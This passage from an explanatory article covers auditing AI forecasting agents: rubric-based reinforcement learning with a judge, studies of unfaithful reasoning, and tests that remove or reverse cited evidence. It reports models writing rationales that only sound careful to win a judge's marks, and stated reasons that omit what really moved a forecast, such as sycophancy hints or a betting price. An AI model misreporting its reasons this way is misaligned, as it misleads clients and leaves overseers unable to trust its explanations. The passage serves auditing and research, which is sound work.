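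The judge also accepts the notes an agent inherits from earlier segments (its belief state) as valid input, because the software has already discarded the pages they were based on. If the judge misses an invented fact when the agent first writes it down, the agent can rely on that fact in later segments without penalty.

### What training on the rubric achieved

The researchers first taught the Qwen3.6 model behind their DeepForecaster agents to keep belief states, using examples that GLM-5.2 had screened for invented facts. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on 680 questions. The model researched each question four times, and GLM-5.2 scored every segment without considering the questions' outcomes. The training made the model more likely to write the kinds of text that scored well.

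They tried two training methods, PPO and GRPO, and repeated both with an ordinary agent that has no belief state. These are the Brier scores of the submitted forecasts on 229 ForecastBench questions:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with belief states | 0.192 | 0.151 | 0.176 |
| Ordinary agent | 0.198 | 0.197 | 0.179 |

The improvement from 0.192 to 0.151 is large, and notable because the model learned only from marks for its process. But the same rubric barely helped the ordinary agent under PPO, which got worse on next-day Polymarket questions. That agent received one mark for a whole run instead of one for each segment, and it skipped the first stage of training, so the table doesn't show which difference mattered.

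### Reasons written for the judge

A model trained on a judge's scores learns to write what scores well, which may include rationales that only sound careful. It might mention a base rate in every rationale, list a counterargument, and then give the forecast it would have given anyway. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that written arguments for or against an answer changed how plausible people and language models rated it. OpenAI's models reacted more strongly than others, possibly because another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, wrote the arguments.

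The SEIPH judge is instructed not to reward length, self-praise or the rubric's vocabulary. Even so, the reasoning in an average run grew from 32,700 tokens to 38,000 after PPO and 41,200 after GRPO. The extra text may have been useful thinking, and the better Brier scores show that PPO improved more than the model's style. But the scores don't show that its reasons became more honest, since a model can improve both its forecasts and its presentation.

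An operator who trains an agent on one judge's marks should have a different judge, and sometimes a person, audit the result. The auditor can also quickly test whether a judge takes the numbers into account by choosing a segment with a well-supported move from 0.55 to 0.70, changing the new forecast to 0.90 and leaving the rest of the text alone. If the mark for proportion stays at 2, the judge is grading the prose rather than the size of the move.

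### Why a written reason may not be the cause

A language model's forecast depends on everything in its context, including the articles, its notes, its previous forecast and the wording of the question. The model writes its reason for an update from that same context, but nothing guarantees that the reason will mention what changed the forecast.

The model may also have settled on the forecast before it writes any reasoning. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained for forecasting. The model answered open-ended questions by naming an answer and its confidence in it. In some runs, the researchers left the reasoning blank and made the model answer immediately. On 67 per cent of questions, the immediate answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning. Its confidence was nearly the same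 either way, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The articles were already in the prompt, so the model could have used them properly without writing anything. An agent that chooses its next search by reasoning about the last one probably depends more on what it writes.

Most of the evidence on whether models' stated reasons are faithful comes from exam questions. Researchers add a hint to a question, find the cases in which it changed the model's answer, and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. When Chen and colleagues did this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young (2026) repeated the design in *Lie to Me* with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions, and the rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.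 Model family and training predicted the rate better than model size did.

Sycophancy hints had one of the lowest acknowledgement rates, 53.9 per cent. An agent that raises its forecast because the client expects the budget to pass may therefore give a different reason. In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers, so a log that keeps only the final rationale would lose most of them.

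The exact rates are uncertain because someone has to judge what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A hint in an exam question is also a cruder influence than a month of news.

Sarfati and colleagues also tested forecasting itself, with the smaller Eternis-Forecaster 8B. They took 354 questions with news articles in the prompt, removed one article at a time, and compared the average of three new answers with the average of three answers to the full prompt. In 460 of 1,303 comparisons, the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those 460, or 23 per cent, the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it does between identical runs, which the researchers call stealth influence.

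Chance could explain many of these cases. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.08, as they did for the Opus agent that Liptay and colleagues ran repeatedly, the difference between two averages of three has a standard deviation of 0.065. About 44 per cent of comparisons would then differ by more than five percentage points even if the missing article had no effect, and the observed share was 35 per cent. The 8B model may vary less than that agent, but when a forecast changed by chance, the article had no influence that the reasoning could have disclosed. The 23 per cent is therefore better read as a reason to use more runs than as a rate of concealment.

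The same model's stated reasons mentioned dramatic evidence much more often. When the researchers inserted one fabricated article into each of 489 prompts, the model followed and cited it on 81.2 per cent of questions, and followed it without mentioning it on 2.5 per cent. Zhang and Stadie likewise found that most rationales named the invented event. Stated reasons seem fairly reliable for identifying a single striking story, but less so for quieter influences, such as a client's opinion.

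### What reasons add to an observer's predictions

A reason doesn't have to be a complete account of the cause to be useful. If it describes the agent's criteria correctly, somebody who reads it should be better at predicting what the agent will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then predicts the first one's decision about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

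$$\text{normalized gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06 out of a possible 0.20, or 30 per cent. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Explanations from other models that had reached the same decision helped less, even when those models were stronger, so a model's explanations seem to draw on some information about its own criteria that other models lack.

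Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it preferred not to intervene, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test on yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. Explanations raised prediction accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weak judge and 15 for a strong one. Explanations written after the answer helped slightly more than step-by-step reasoning written before it, so a reason can describe an agent's behaviour well even when it played no part in producing the answer.

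An auditor can use a logged reason in the same way. The good entry implies that the party's promise matters because its six seats create a majority. If the agent still forecasts 0.70 in a copy of the context where the party has only one seat, too few to give the government a majority, the reason does not correctly predict the agent's behaviour.

### Removing or reversing the cited evidence

The most direct test of a cause is to change it. Removing a suspect source shows how much a forecast depends on it, and the auditor can compare that amount with what the log claims. The good entry attributes the whole rise from 0.55 to 0.70 to the party's promise, a change of 0.65 in log-odds. Suppose the list of pages read also contains a betting price of 0.72, which the reason doesn't mention. The auditor runs the agent twenty times on each of four versions of the saved context:

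| Version of the context | Average forecast | Change in log-odds from the full context |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent had | 0.70 | – |
| Without the promise and articles that repeat it | 0.67 | −0.14 |
| Without the betting price | 0.59 | −0.48 |
| With the promise changed to a refusal | 0.64 | −0.27 |

If the log were right, removing the promise would lower the forecast from 0.70 to about 0.55. The forecast falls only to 0.67, so the promise accounts for roughly a fifth of the claimed effect (0.14/0.65 in log-odds). Even that three-point difference could be chance, because the standard deviation between runs is 0.08. The betting price accounts for about three-quarters, so the agent mostly followed the market, although its log credited the party's promise.

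The 0.70 forecast may still be good, but a client who compares it with the market's price would wrongly count them as two independent opinions.

The reversal is a second check. A refusal should lower the budget's chances, so an agent that relied on the party's position would end well below 0.55. Reversing the evidence usually changes the forecast more than deleting it does, which makes a real effect easier to detect. But the reversed evidence can contradict the rest of what the agent reads. If it sees a refusal alongside a high betting price, it may conclude that the report of the refusal is wrong, so the auditor should repeat the reversal without the price.

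These tests take less computation if the software can restart a run in the middle. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes ActiveGraph, which copies a run's recorded events up to a chosen point and reuses the stored model and tool responses. An auditor who changes one thing at step 150 of a 200-step run has to rerun only the steps from 150 onwards. If the agent can still search after that point, the auditor also has to remove the deleted article from the search results, or the agent may find it again.

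### Letting the reason produce the number

Another approach is to have software calculate the forecast from the logged reasons, so that the link between them is a matter of arithmetic. The Belief Engine, described by Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, does this for agents in simulated debates. It works as follows:

1. A language model breaks each incoming message into separate arguments and labels each one as for or against the proposition.
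2. A language model or a classifier trained on people's ratings of arguments gives each argument a strength from 0 to 1. If two arguments on the same side are nearly the same, only the stronger one counts.
3. The software computes the agent's stance from the stored arguments.
4. The agent's language model receives the stance and writes a reply that expresses it.

The stance $S$ runs from −1 (opposed) to 1 (in favour):

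$$L=\sum_i d_i\ln(1+s_i w_i),\qquad S=\frac{2}{1+e^{-L}}-1$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 for an argument in favour and −1 for one against, and $s_i$ is the argument's strength. The weight $w_i$ is set by "anchoring" for arguments the agent starts with and by "uptake" for those it hears later. Suppose an agent starts with a favourable argument of strength 0.8 and then hears an opposing one of strength 0.6. With anchoring at 0.7 and uptake at 0.4, $L$ is ln 1.56 − ln 1.24 = 0.23, and the stance is 0.11. Raising uptake to 1 changes the stance to −0.01.

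An auditor can trace any change of stance to particular arguments and repeat the sum. But the strengths measure how good an argument seems, not its likelihood ratio. With uptake at 1, the highest value the researchers tested, even a perfect argument only doubles the odds. So a budget forecast would give too little weight to the largest opposition party's promise, which has a likelihood ratio of 4.6.

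The formula also described people only slightly better than assuming that nobody changed their mind. When Yang and colleagues applied it to 2,495 records of people's opinions before and after online discussions, its typical error was 0.466 on the stance scale, against 0.489 for that assumption. It did much better for people who moved in the direction of the arguments they had heard, but the researchers could identify those people only from their final opinions.

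WorldFork builds its forecasts from possible futures instead of arguments. Wen and Gui, in *WorldFork*, describe software that turns a question into branching timelines, each with its actors, constraints and a share of the total probability, called path mass. A simple version for the budget might have three branches:

| Branch | Path mass | Chance that the budget passes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
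| The small party supports the government | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| The party abstains | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| The government calls an early election | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.59 |

If the party then promises its votes, a reviewer can see which branch should grow and recalculate the total. On 24 settled questions with identifying details masked, branching improved the Brier score from 0.282 to 0.214. The 0.282 is worse than the score from always answering 0.50. Branching did better on 17 of the 24 questions (p = 0.064), and the interval for the average improvement includes zero. The masking may not have hidden every outcome from the model. Wen and Gui also report in *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks* that they explored several comparisons, which makes a lucky result more likely. They treat the numbers as descriptive.

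Some branches may end without an answer. If branches with a total probability of 0.54 end in "yes", 0.36 in "no" and 0.10 in neither, the forecast is 0.60 when the software ignores the unresolved branches and 0.54 when it counts them as "no". The log should therefore also include the rule for calculating the final forecast.

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditForecast, the method that stays closest to Bayes' rule. Like LEAP, it multiplies the odds of a base probability by a likelihood ratio for each factor. The agent calculates the base probability from a statistical model where one suits the question, and the factors cover only what that model leaves out. On 37 Polymarket events, AuditForecast scored 0.076 (lower is better), compared with 0.082 when the agent weighed the same kinds of factors in prose. The sample is small, but the result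 gives no sign that making the calculation explicit reduces accuracy.

### The judgement left in the weights

Checking the arithmetic confirms that the logged weights produce the forecast, but the weights may not reflect the agent's real reasons, because it can choose them to reach a number it already favours. An agent that starts at 0.55 and favours 0.70 can give the party's promise a likelihood ratio of 1.91, or give two factors ratios of 1.5 and 1.27. Both sets of weights lead to 0.70, and the arithmetic is correct in each case.

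Cao and colleagues audited the weights for questions about share prices. After each question closed, a language model reconstructed what had happened and compared it with the agent's factors. It rated 73 per cent of the factors as having the right direction and 66 per cent as having the right size. The agent overstated factors much more often than it understated them. Because the model had access to the outcome, these figures reflect the agent's luck as well as its skill.

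The choice of factors also involves judgement. News of a ceasefire involving Iran was a main cause of a broad rise in the market during one set of share-price forecasts, which closed on 22 April 2026. The agent often mentioned the ceasefire in its search summaries but listed it as a factor in only about half of the forecasts. The base probability varied for similar reasons. Over 90 per cent of the forecasts in one group used the same type of formula, but the agent sometimes used the share price's past volatility as the input and sometimes the volatility implied by option prices.

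An auditor can find this kind of inconsistency before outcomes are known by comparing forecasts with each other. If the agent gives a ceasefire a ratio of 1.5 when forecasting one airline's shares but doesn't mention it when forecasting another's, it should be able to point to a difference between the airlines. As with ordinary updates, the auditor can also ask for each weight in runs where the agent can't see the forecast. If the ratio for the party's promise averages 1.4 in those runs instead of 1.91, the forecast should have been 0.63.
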